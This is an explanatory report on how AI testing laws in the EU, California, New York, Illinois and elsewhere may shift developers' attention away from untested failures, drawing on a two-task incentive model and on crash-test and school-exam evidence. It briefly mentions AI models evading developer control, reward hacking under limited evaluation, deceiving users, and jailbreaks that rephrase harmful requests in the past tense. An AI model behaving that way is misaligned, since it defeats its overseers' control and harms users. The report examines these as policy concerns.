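# How legally required AI tests shape which failures developers look for

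## What are AI developers legally required to test for?

An AI evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. Developers run some evaluations voluntarily, for example to find faults before customers do, but since 2023 several governments have required them to run particular ones or to publish what they find. Most of these laws name the qualities they cover. A New York City rule covers bias by sex and race in hiring software, while a Californian law covers help with mass-casualty weapons and a few other routes to catastrophe. Developers can no longer skip the qualities these laws name, but AI systems also fail in many ways that no law lists. A company with a limited number of testers might assign them all to the listed qualities and stop looking for other failures, or never start. Whether companies do this is disputed, and it depends partly on what the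 laws require.

The simplest evaluation is a set of questions with known answers. In a task-based evaluation, testers give the model a job, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and record how far it gets. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail, for instance by finding prompts that get around its refusals. A human uplift study compares people who have the model's help with people who don't. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, and others measure what it tends to do. For example, a model may be quite able to deceive its user but hardly ever do it. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, such as through biological weapons or cyberattacks.

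A *required test* is an evaluation that AI developers or users must carry out under a law, or under a code that companies use to show compliance with a law. The *required property* is the quality that the test measures. An *untested failure* is a harmful behaviour or effect that no required test covers.

### How a rule can be written

Legislators who want AI tested have to decide who chooses what to test. They can write a *closed list* of properties, and developers then have to test only those. Under an *open duty*, each developer has to find out for itself which risks its system poses, and having tested everything on a legislator's list is no defence.

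Most American states with such laws take a lighter approach. They require a company to publish and follow a *safety framework*, its own policy on which severe risks it tracks, how it tests for them and what it does about the results. Officials don't prescribe any tests, but the company must run the ones it has promised. Companies usually report the results in a *system card*, the document on tests and safeguards that they publish with a model.

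Real laws mix these types, and a law can be open about methods while its list of subjects is closed.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists four duties for these providers: evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and keep it secure. The Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties. They have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaches since August 2, 2026.

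The detail sits in a Code of Practice. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that signs gets a recognised way of showing that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code obliges signatories to assess four risks for every model it covers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including any significant lowering of the barriers for people who want to make them;
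- loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning that the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks;
- harmful manipulation, roughly the use of a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Beyond these four, the Code requires signatories to compile their own list of further risks, starting from five very broad types (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole). The examples they must draw on include public mental health, non-discrimination, privacy and non-human welfare.

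A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. A fault that weaker models share may therefore not count, however common it is. For example, inventing legal citations could harm many people and still not qualify. Each provider initially decides which risks qualify, so two signatories could end up with rather different lists beyond the four compulsory risks.

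### California, New York and Illinois

California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, was the first American law on catastrophic risk from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

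Everything in SB 53 turns on its definition of catastrophic risk. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property losses of over $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the incident must involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
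- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

Many harms fall outside this definition. A chatbot that gives slightly wrong medical advice to millions of people might do enormous total harm, but it isn't covered because there is no single incident and the harm doesn't arise by a listed route. Discrimination and damage to users' mental health aren't covered either. For cyberattacks, the definition covers a model that attacks without meaningful human oversight, so it seems to exclude a model that coaches a human hacker through each step. The EU's wording would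 include that model because it refers to "enabling" attacks.

The main duties in California's law apply to a company with annual revenue above $500 million whose model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The company must write, publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risk, and it must publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that the law sets no standards or methods for the framework. Before the final vote, legislators removed a requirement for outside audits. So California requires disclosure directly, but it requires only the testing that a company has promised to do.

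The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law, with the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same thresholds. Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each item in their framework. A company that violates its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to a legal alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

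The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition. It also requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether the developer has complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. The Act does not require the auditor to test the model or to say whether the framework left out an important risk. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the governor signed the Act on July 6, 2026. Most provisions take effect on January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit duties take effect a year later.

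There is a reasonable case for leaving so much to the companies. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This argument is persuasive for test methods, since a test that was hard in 2025 may be trivial a year later. It is less persuasive for the subjects of the tests, because the three states already prescribe those by listing the routes to catastrophe in their statutes. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. That review covers whom the law binds, but not the definition of catastrophic risk, which contains the list of dangers. In New York and Illinois, the responsible agencies will publish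 yearly reports that may recommend changes to any part of the law, starting in 2028 and 2029 respectively.

The thresholds further limit which models the laws cover. CSIS cites outside estimates from May 2026 that only three models exceed the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and that around fifteen more fall between it and the lower European threshold. These estimates are uncertain and the count has probably changed since, but a model can be near the frontier without being covered by the state laws at all.

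### Narrower rules, and the whole list

Two older rules cover properties that the frontier laws leave out. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them within the past year for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity. China's Interim Measures for generative AI require providers of services offered to the public that could sway public opinion to carry out a security assessment, mostly for banned content.

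| Rule | Whom it binds | Required properties | Is testing itself compulsory? | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (presumed above 10²⁵ operations) | The Code's four fixed risks, plus any systemic risk the provider identifies | Yes | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risk by the listed routes | No: disclosure, plus whatever the company's framework promises | January 1, 2026 |
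| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly compliance audit | January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies that use automated hiring tools | Bias by sex and by race or ethnicity | Yes | Enforcement since July 5, 2023 |
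| China's Interim Measures | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Chiefly banned content | Yes, for services that could sway public opinion | August 15, 2023 |

### Bills that could change the picture

Massachusetts may go further than any other state. Its Senate voted on July 24, 2026 to require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk, every four months according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. This would make testing itself compulsory and have someone other than the developer do it, though the tests would again be for catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether the provision will become law. It is part of an economic development bill, and the House version has no such clause, according to Mendelsohn (2026), *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*.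 Negotiators from the two chambers have been working on a compromise since July 30 and had still not agreed on one by December 3. If they don't finish by January 5, 2027, the bill will expire with the session. Michigan also has a bill that would require outside audits, but in June CSIS judged it far from final approval.

In Congress, members of both parties have drafted bills that would override much of this. A House draft of June 2026, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, leading developers would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a different text that would also override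 state AI laws, place a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A duty of care generally means an obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm of any kind, so the Senate text might come closer to an open duty than any state law now in force, depending on the final wording.

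For now, federal testing before release is voluntary. According to CSIS, a June 2026 executive order allows companies to give the government early access to their models. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

### Displacement, plain neglect and spillover

Suppose a city requires every restaurant to record its fridge temperatures twice a day. A year later, an inspector finds thick grease in one kitchen's extractor duct, creating a fire hazard. Did the temperature rule, which didn't cover ducts, cause the problem?

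Perhaps the cook used to clean the duct every Friday and now spends that time on the fridge log. This is *displacement*, a fall in attention to an untested failure caused by a required test for something else. Or perhaps nobody had ever cleaned the duct, and nobody would have cleaned it this year even without the log. This is *plain neglect*, the lack of attention that would have existed without any required test. A required test can also increase attention to a failure it doesn't cover, which is *spillover*. For example, a cook who has to reach past the stove twice a day to read a thermometer may notice the grease and deal with it. An AI company could get the same benefit if it hired testers to comply with a law and they then used the same tools to look for other failures.

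Displacement and plain neglect can also add up in one kitchen. Say the duct needs two hours of cleaning a week, the cook would have given it one hour without the rule, and she now gives it half an hour. The shortfall is an hour and a half. One hour of that is plain neglect, and only the remaining half hour is displacement. In general:

effect of the rule = attention with the rule − attention there would have been without it

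A negative result is displacement and a positive one is spillover. If the result is zero, any shortfall that remains is plain neglect.

The inspector can observe only the first term. A greasy duct looks the same whether the cook gave up cleaning it or never began. Someone has to estimate what would have happened without the rule, by looking at the same kitchen before the rule took effect or at similar kitchens in a town without one. Both comparisons are imperfect, since the restaurant may have changed owners and the other town may have stricter fire insurers, but the question can't be answered without at least one of them.

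Both comparisons are weak for frontier AI. Comparing the years before and after the law reveals little because the leading developers were already writing safety frameworks, which SB 53's preamble describes as an existing industry practice. If a company tested for biological weapons and ignored some other danger both before and after 2026, the law may have changed nothing. Comparing jurisdictions is hard because the same few companies sell the same models nearly everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws already amount to a de facto national standard, which leaves few comparable American developers outside the rules. An AI failure that appears on no legal list is an untested failure by definition, but calling it displacement requires showing that developers would have looked harder for it without the list.

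## Why might a required test draw attention away from other failures?

Schools faced this problem long before AI developers did. If a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores, the teachers may work harder, but they may also stop teaching what isn't tested. In the standard analysis, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed out that performance pay affects how people divide their attention between their duties. Economists had mostly treated it as a way to make people work harder.

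### A worker with two tasks

In their model, an employer hires a worker for several tasks. The worker decides how much effort to put into each one and bears a personal cost that depends on the whole mix. The employer can't observe effort, only imperfect measures of the results, such as test scores, and some tasks have no measure at all. She pays a fixed wage plus a bonus on whatever she can measure. The worker then adds effort to each task until the cost of a little more equals the reward for it.

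The effect of the bonus on the unmeasured task depends on whether the two tasks are substitutes or complements. They are *substitutes* if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, for example because both have to fit into the same working day, and *complements* if effort on one makes the other easier. A bonus for basic-skills scores takes a teacher's time away from creative thinking if teaching the two are substitutes, but helps both if they are complements.

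Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people do some work without a bonus. In their example, teachers on a fixed salary would still teach some creative thinking. If they taught none, the bonus could not draw effort away from it.

Now put an AI developer in the worker's place and a legislature in the employer's. Let *a* be the developer's effort to find problems with a required property, such as help with biological weapons, and let *b* be its effort to find an untested failure, such as bad medical advice. The developer already gains something from both searches because failures cost it customers and reputation. Say it gains 1 per unit of effort on each. A law with fines then raises the reward for *a* to *p*, while the reward for *b* stays at 1. The cost of effort is:

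cost = ½(a² + b²) + γab

The first part makes each extra hour of a search more expensive than the last. The number γ (gamma), which lies between −1 and 1, describes how the searches interact. It is positive if they compete and negative if they help each other. The developer does best when the cost of a little more effort equals the reward on both searches:

a + γb = p

b + γa = 1

Solving these two equations gives:

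a = (p − γ) / (1 − γ²)

b = (1 − γp) / (1 − γ²)

Suppose the law raises *p* from 1 to 1.8:

| How the searches interact | γ | *a* before → after | *b* before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 0.5 | 0.67 → 1.73 | 0.67 → 0.13 |
| They don't affect each other | 0 | 1 → 1.8 | 1 → 1 |
| They share tools and staff | −0.3 | 1.43 → 2.31 | 1.43 → 1.69 |

The first row shows displacement and the last shows spillover. In the first row, the developer's total effort rises from 1.33 to 1.87 even though effort on the untested failure falls by 80%. So a company can truthfully report that it has expanded its safety testing even though the law has led it to neglect another failure. If *p* reached 2, the developer would stop looking for the untested failure.

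The law can still be a good idea even if it displaces other searches. Each extra unit of *a* reduces *b* by γ units, which is half a unit in the first row. Leaving aside the developer's own costs, the law does net good there if a unit of search for the required property prevents more than half as much harm as a unit of search for the untested failure. Holmstrom and Milgrom make a similar comparison for employers, in which the best bonus for a measured task is zero if the unmeasured task is valuable enough and competes strongly enough with it. They use this to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders a bonus for finishing on time. Such a bonus would be easy to write into a contract, but the builder might earn it by working with less care and attention to detail, which the homeowner can't measure.

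The numbers in the example are invented, and the theory doesn't determine whether γ is positive or negative for a real developer. It could be positive because few people can design a good test for help with biological weapons, and those who can might otherwise be looking for other failures. It could be negative because software that runs thousands of test conversations can be reused for almost any subject. The time frame may also matter, since γ could be strongly positive in the month before a launch but close to zero over two years, when a company can hire more people.

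Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, use the same framework to prove that an AI system will put too little effort into any quality that its evaluation doesn't cover. The theorem doesn't show that required tests cause displacement, because it concerns the AI system's effort, not the developer's. It also assumes a fixed budget of effort, so more effort on one quality leaves less for the others, whereas a company can enlarge its budget or reuse its tools.

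Another of their results shows how testing can fall behind as an AI agent gains tools. An agent with 10 tools has 45 possible pairs of tools, and one with 20 has 190. If a fixed share of those pairs can fail in their own way, possible failures grow much faster than the number of tools. Unless spending on tests keeps up, the tests cover a shrinking share of what can go wrong. This is a reason to expect developers to neglect many failures even without a law.

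### Four mechanisms

At least four things could lead a company to look for a narrower range of failures once a law requires a particular test. They can occur together, but they leave different evidence.

The simplest reason is that tests compete for staff and time. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that companies design their evaluations to confirm that a model is ready to launch, rather than to find as many failures as possible, and that commercial competition shortens the time available for attacking the model. If so, adding a required test to an already tight schedule may mean dropping an optional one. However, the same pressure would reduce optional testing even without a law, so a rushed schedule isn't itself evidence that a required test has replaced optional ones.

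Legal risk may also discourage a company from looking for failures that no test requires, because its findings could later be used against it in court. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) describes how this works for chemicals in the United States. People who sue over a slow-acting harm must first produce research linking the product to their injury. A manufacturer that studies its product may supply that evidence against itself, while one that does no research can usually avoid liability because nobody else is likely to do it either. Wagner concludes that it is rational for manufacturers to remain ignorant of the harm.

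*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) reaches a related result with a mathematical model in which a firm can pay to learn how dangerous its product is. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm publishes good news and keeps quiet about bad news, and customers can't tell whether a silent firm is hiding something or never looked. Knowledge is worth less to a firm that must disclose bad news too, so fewer firms pay to find out when disclosure is mandatory.

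A government could prevent this by requiring firms to investigate every risk, but regulators don't know enough to do that. As Polinsky and Shavell note, American rules required mattress makers to test for fire resistance but not for the toxicity of the smoke. A mattress maker that tested the smoke anyway might gain a little from a good result, but a bad result would leave it with a damaging document on file.

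VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect similar pressure at AI companies. They think lawyers will probably push for less candour, because the developers that warn most honestly about their models also create the most evidence that harm was foreseeable. The two journalists are forecasting and don't report any case of this.

Better evidence that companies think this way comes from social media. *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026) reports that in September 2021, after press coverage of Meta's own research on Instagram and teenage girls, Mark Zuckerberg asked his senior managers whether the company should stop researching harms to users' mental health. 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* quotes an email in which he wrote that Apple didn't seem to study such things and that "This has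 worked surprisingly well for them." But Zuckerberg was reacting to bad publicity, not to a required test. His email shows that an executive may weigh the drawbacks of knowing about harms, but not whether a legal list of tests increases those drawbacks.

Required tests could draw attention away from other failures if passing them gave a company some legal protection. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, warns against giving companies blanket immunity in exchange for a certificate that they meet a standard. A company with that immunity would have little legal reason to look for other failures. Partial protection might be worse, because a company that had passed every required test would look careful until someone found a memo about a different failure.

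Developers also have legal reasons to look for failures that a required test doesn't cover. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), American product law can treat sellers as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed, so a company can't always avoid liability by staying ignorant. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that openness about safety reduces the liability of responsible developers.

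Which side is right probably depends on the failure. Wagner limits her argument to harms that take a long time to appear, because the cause of an immediate harm is much easier to prove. If an AI agent deletes a customer's database, the logs will probably show what happened. If a chatbot gradually worsens some users' depression, the only good evidence may be a study the company decided not to do. The incentive to stay ignorant should therefore be strongest for slow harms with many possible causes.

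Strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful, would remove part of this incentive. Support for applying it to AI was growing in October 2026, according to *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026). In Polinsky and Shavell's model, mandatory disclosure no longer discourages research under strict liability, because customers are compensated for any harm and don't need to worry about the risk. But victims would normally still have to prove that the product caused their injury, so the problem Wagner describes with slow harms would remain.

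Passing a required test can also reassure people too much, so that they look less for other failures. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "evaluation deception" for results that are valid in a narrow setting but taken as evidence of broader safety. A manager who sees a good result on a required test may approve fewer optional ones, and a customer may skip its own checks. Good evidence shows that test results can be narrow. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers have got around models' safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. It is much less clear how often a good result leads people to stop looking for other failures.

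The fourth mechanism is that developers rely partly on tests built by outside researchers and vendors, who have good reason to build the tests that the law makes companies buy. Gaikwad (2026) explains in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that a benchmark, meaning a standard set of test questions or tasks, covers harms that someone chose in advance, so even thorough testing with it misses harms outside the set. Gaikwad found that English benchmarks missed harms that a current model produced when prompted in other languages.

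Researchers can also concentrate on a few subjects without any law. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), published the month the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, found that existing benchmarks dealt overwhelmingly with invented facts, bias and unreliability. One question set, BBQ, accounted for 96.4% of all bias evaluation. There were no established benchmarks for cyber offence or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, two of the four compulsory risks in the EU's Code. This pattern already existed when the duties took effect, so they can't have caused it. If the law does influence which tests are developed, the number of benchmarks for those two risks should have grown since then.

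Each mechanism predicts something that an observer could check:

| Mechanism | What an observer should find | Where the effect should be weak |
|---|---|---|
| Competition for staff and time | Hours spent on untested failures fall when the rule takes effect, especially just before launches | Companies that give the required test to separate staff |
| Legal risk | Staff write less down, and research on slow, hard-to-trace harms stops first | Failures whose cause is obvious to outsiders |
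| A passed test taken as proof of safety | Optional tests and customers' own checks decline after a pass, but not after a fail | Companies still waiting for their results |
| Outside tools follow the law | New benchmarks and products cluster around the required properties over several years | Companies that build their own tests |

The timing of a decline in optional testing can help separate these explanations. If the decline starts before the results of the required test arrive, reassurance can't be the cause. Outside tools can make the law's effect harder to detect, because developers that the law doesn't cover may use the same tools. Both groups would then narrow their search, and comparing them would show no effect of the law.

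### How this differs from Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law concerns a related but different problem. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to AI benchmarks. If developers train a model on data that include the test questions, or publish only their best scores, the score no longer shows the ability the test was supposed to measure.

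Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a case that helps distinguish Goodhart's law from displacement. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography classes answers to questions on the state's tests of basic skills. Their scores were then a poor measure of their basic skills, which is an example of Goodhart's law. It would have been displacement if a colleague had taught basic skills honestly but dropped essay writing to make time, because her pupils' scores would have been accurate while their essays got worse.

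A developer might train its model to refuse the exact questions in a biological weapons test, while the model still answers the same questions when they are reworded. The test would then no longer accurately measure how useful the model is for building weapons. Another developer might actually make its model less useful for building weapons but stop checking its medical advice. The test would still be accurate, but the harm would come from the medical advice, which the test doesn't cover.

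The remedies differ too. Fresh questions, or unannounced tests like those the economist Edward Lazear modelled, can catch a developer that has prepared for particular questions. But fresh questions on the same subject give developers no reason to check subjects the test doesn't cover, such as medical advice. They could even increase displacement, since cheating on a test usually takes less work than improving the model, and the extra staff would have to come from other work.

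If people treat a required test as a measure of overall safety, they can easily confuse a developer gaming the test with a developer neglecting other failures, because either can make the score a less accurate measure. To tell which has happened, an investigator has to check whether the score still measures the property named in the law.

### Would companies test anything without a mandate?

Many companies might not look for failures at all unless a law made them. Wagner reported that more than 80% of the chemicals then on the market had no toxicity research available. If AI companies would behave like chemical manufacturers, a narrow required test is far better than what they would do otherwise.

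In the model, a required test does not always reduce the search for other failures. Suppose a company gains nothing from either search before the law, so it makes no effort on *a* or *b*. The law then raises the reward for *a* to 1.8. If the searches compete, *b* stays at zero, so the law adds a useful test without displacing anything. If they share tools and staff (γ = −0.3), *b* rises from zero to 0.59, even though the company still gets no direct reward for it.

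A mandate can also lead developers to produce records they otherwise wouldn't. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that, without a duty to document risks, developers in safety-critical fields have an incentive to suppress evidence of danger, and it notes that lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing. Legal protection for people who report failures might also help, but it doesn't require anyone to run the tests that could reveal those failures.

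This is a strong argument for requiring some tests, especially from companies that do none. But the comparison with chemicals is imperfect, because users notice many AI failures within days, while a cancer may take decades to appear. AI companies therefore have more commercial reason to look for failures. The argument is also weaker for the leading frontier developers, which were writing safety frameworks before the law required them and so had voluntary work that a requirement could displace. And it supports an open duty to test at least as well as a closed list of required tests, since either would force an idle company to start testing.

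## What happened to untested qualities in cars, schools and nursing homes?

Economic theory doesn't settle whether a required test reduces or increases attention to other failures, but researchers have measured what happened in some older industries. American crash ratings, school exams and nursing-home scores each gave organisations a strong reason to improve some qualities and little reason to improve others, and researchers later checked what happened to the others. The clearest evidence that effort shifted away from untested qualities is in how schools used their time. The best-known car example looks more like neglect of an untested quality than a shift of effort away from it.

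### Crash tests

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has crash-tested cars and published ratings since 1995. No law requires carmakers to do well in its tests, but buyers see the ratings and carmakers want its awards. In 2012 it added a "small overlap" test, in which a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph with only the outer quarter of its front, on the driver's side. This imitates hitting a tree or utility pole with one corner, and the impact largely misses the structure that absorbs an ordinary frontal crash. At first about 10% of the vehicles earned a good rating and 40% a poor one, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

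Carmakers responded quickly. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that by June 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating. When the institute's engineers crashed the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, only one did well enough for a good rating there too. "Intrusion" in the table is how far the crash pushed the car's structure into the space where people sit.

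| Model | Passenger-side rating | Passenger-side structure compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Similar |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Almost identical |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion |
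| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion |

The Rogue's door-hinge pillar tore off and the RAV4's door came open. With the bumper covers removed, engineers could see that both vehicles were built differently on each side. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, but their passenger sides were clearly weaker, so inspection alone would have missed the problem in those two models. Mueller and Nolan (2016) give intrusion as the main reason passengers fared worse than drivers in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, their conference paper on these crashes.

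The RAV4's history suggests that the driver-side test led to much better protection for drivers without changing it for passengers. IIHS's *Small overlap front* results for the 2013 model show 31 cm of intrusion at the lower door hinge on the driver's side. Toyota then reinforced that side, and IIHS measured 9 cm at the same point in the 2015 model. On the passenger's side, which Toyota did not reinforce, the figure was 40 cm. IIHS applies that passenger-side result to every RAV4 from 2013 to 2018 because the structure there stayed the same.

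This is plain neglect, unless Toyota would have strengthened the passenger's side had there been no driver-side test. That seems unlikely, since the driver's side was also weak before Toyota reinforced it. But the evidence is incomplete. IIHS has no passenger-side results from before 2012 for any model, including the RAV4, and the old driver's side is only a rough substitute because the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals can brace that side a little.

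The Encore, by contrast, may be a case of spillover. Mays, in *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*, lists it among the cars that improved their driver-side scores through structural changes without a full redesign. Its two sides performed almost identically in 2016, so unless its passenger side had been stronger from the start, Buick must have strengthened both sides for a test that measured only one. The CR-V had a similar history and only a small gap between its sides, which fits Honda's statement to Mays that it designs both sides for the same level of protection. Toyota declined to comment. The same test seems to have produced plain neglect at one company and spillover at another, in the same class of car.

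IIHS had encouraged companies to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles sooner, so carmakers weren't simply exploiting a gap in the test. An IIHS spokesman described this to Mays as a short-term "Band-Aid approach" for cars that predated the test, and said the institute expected new designs to protect both sides equally. Starting with the driver's side made sense because every car has a driver and many have no passenger, though more than 1,600 right-front passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014. IIHS later found that drivers of vehicles with a good driver-side rating were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles with a poor one.

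The engineers also ran a spot check with the institute's older "moderate overlap" test, in which 40% of the car's front hits a barrier with a crushable face. They crashed the CR-V and the RAV4 on the passenger's side, and both did well enough for a good rating. The right side of the RAV4 therefore protected a passenger well in this test but badly in the small overlap test. Becky Mueller, who led the study, attributed this difference to testing in other countries. Carmakers sell many models worldwide, and in countries where the driver sits on the right, testers run the moderate overlap test on that side. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so nobody was testing the right side in that kind of crash.

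Mueller's explanation is plausible, but the spot check covered only two cars, and timing is another possible reason. The moderate overlap test dates from 1995, so engineers had designed these cars with it in mind from the beginning, whereas the small overlap test was introduced when many models were halfway through their production lives. In a federal test described in *NHTSA Oblique Crash Test Results*, Saunders, Parent and Ames drove a heavy moving barrier at an angle into each side of three models with good or acceptable small overlap ratings, and the damage was also of similar size on both sides. One of the three was the 2014 CX-5, whose 2015 version had a clear gap between the sides in the IIHS study. The weakness on the passenger's side seems to have been specific to small overlap crashes.

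### What happened once IIHS rated the other side

In October 2017 IIHS began publishing passenger-side ratings and required a good or acceptable rating for its highest 2018 award. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *On the right side* (2017), and none had the severe structural weakness of the RAV4 or the Rogue. Those two are small SUVs, so this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison. But Mueller noticed that many of the midsize cars had improved passenger airbags, apparently designed for the new test and for one the government was considering.

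Other classes took longer. FenderBender's *Crash Tests Reveal Range of Problems for Midsize SUVs* (2018) reports that six of eight midsize SUVs earned a good or acceptable rating in June 2018. The Ford Explorer did badly, but its structure had also performed poorly on the driver's side, so its weakness wasn't the result of fixing only one side. In another round, five of seven small SUVs earned a good rating, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*. Automotive World's *Most pickups need better passenger side protection* notes that pickups had been slow to improve on the driver's side and also lagged on the passenger's side. By March 2023, virtually every vehicle that IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides.

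The gap had nearly closed within seven years of the 2016 study. Carmakers knew how to protect passengers in these crashes, and most did so once a rating depended on it.

The back seat went untested for much longer. From 1995 the moderate overlap test used one dummy, in the driver's seat. In 2022 IIHS added a second behind the driver, representing a small woman or a 12-year-old. All 15 small SUVs in the first group had good ratings on the original test, but only two earned a good rating on the new version and nine earned a poor one, according to IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022). In vehicles from 2007 onwards, the risk of fatal injury is 46% higher for belted occupants in the back than for those in the front.

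That figure reflects a safer front seat rather than a worse back seat, according to IIHS's *Small cars falter in updated moderate overlap crash test*. Carmakers fitted better airbags and seat belts in the front but rarely in the back. This is plain neglect again, unless carmakers would have spent some of that money on the back seat if no test had rewarded them for protecting the front. IIHS reported that when it required stronger rear protection for its 2025 awards, the number of winning models fell to 48, from 71 a year earlier.

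### School exams

Schools offer better evidence, because Chicago kept testing subjects that carried no consequences. In 1996 the city's public schools began to attach serious penalties to a multiple-choice exam in reading and maths. Pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades who scored below a minimum had to attend summer school, and if they failed again they repeated the year. If fewer than 15% of a school's pupils reached the national norm in reading, the district put the school on probation and could eventually dismiss its staff. Some grades also took exams in science and social studies, but nothing depended on the results.

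In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, Jacob (2002) compared pupils' scores just before and just after the change, adjusting for their backgrounds. The table gives the gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. For comparison, Jacob notes that cutting early-grade classes from 22 pupils to 15 in a Tennessee experiment raised scores by about 0.20 standard deviations. The last column is calculated from Jacob's estimates and covers pupils who had earlier scored in the bottom tenth nationally. Its ranges reflect differences between stronger and weaker schools.

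| Subject | Penalties for low scores? | Average gain | Gain for the weakest pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Yes | 0.23 | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Reading | Yes | 0.17 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Science | No | 0.08 | −0.01 to 0.03 |
| Social studies | No | 0.05 | −0.03 to 0.01 |

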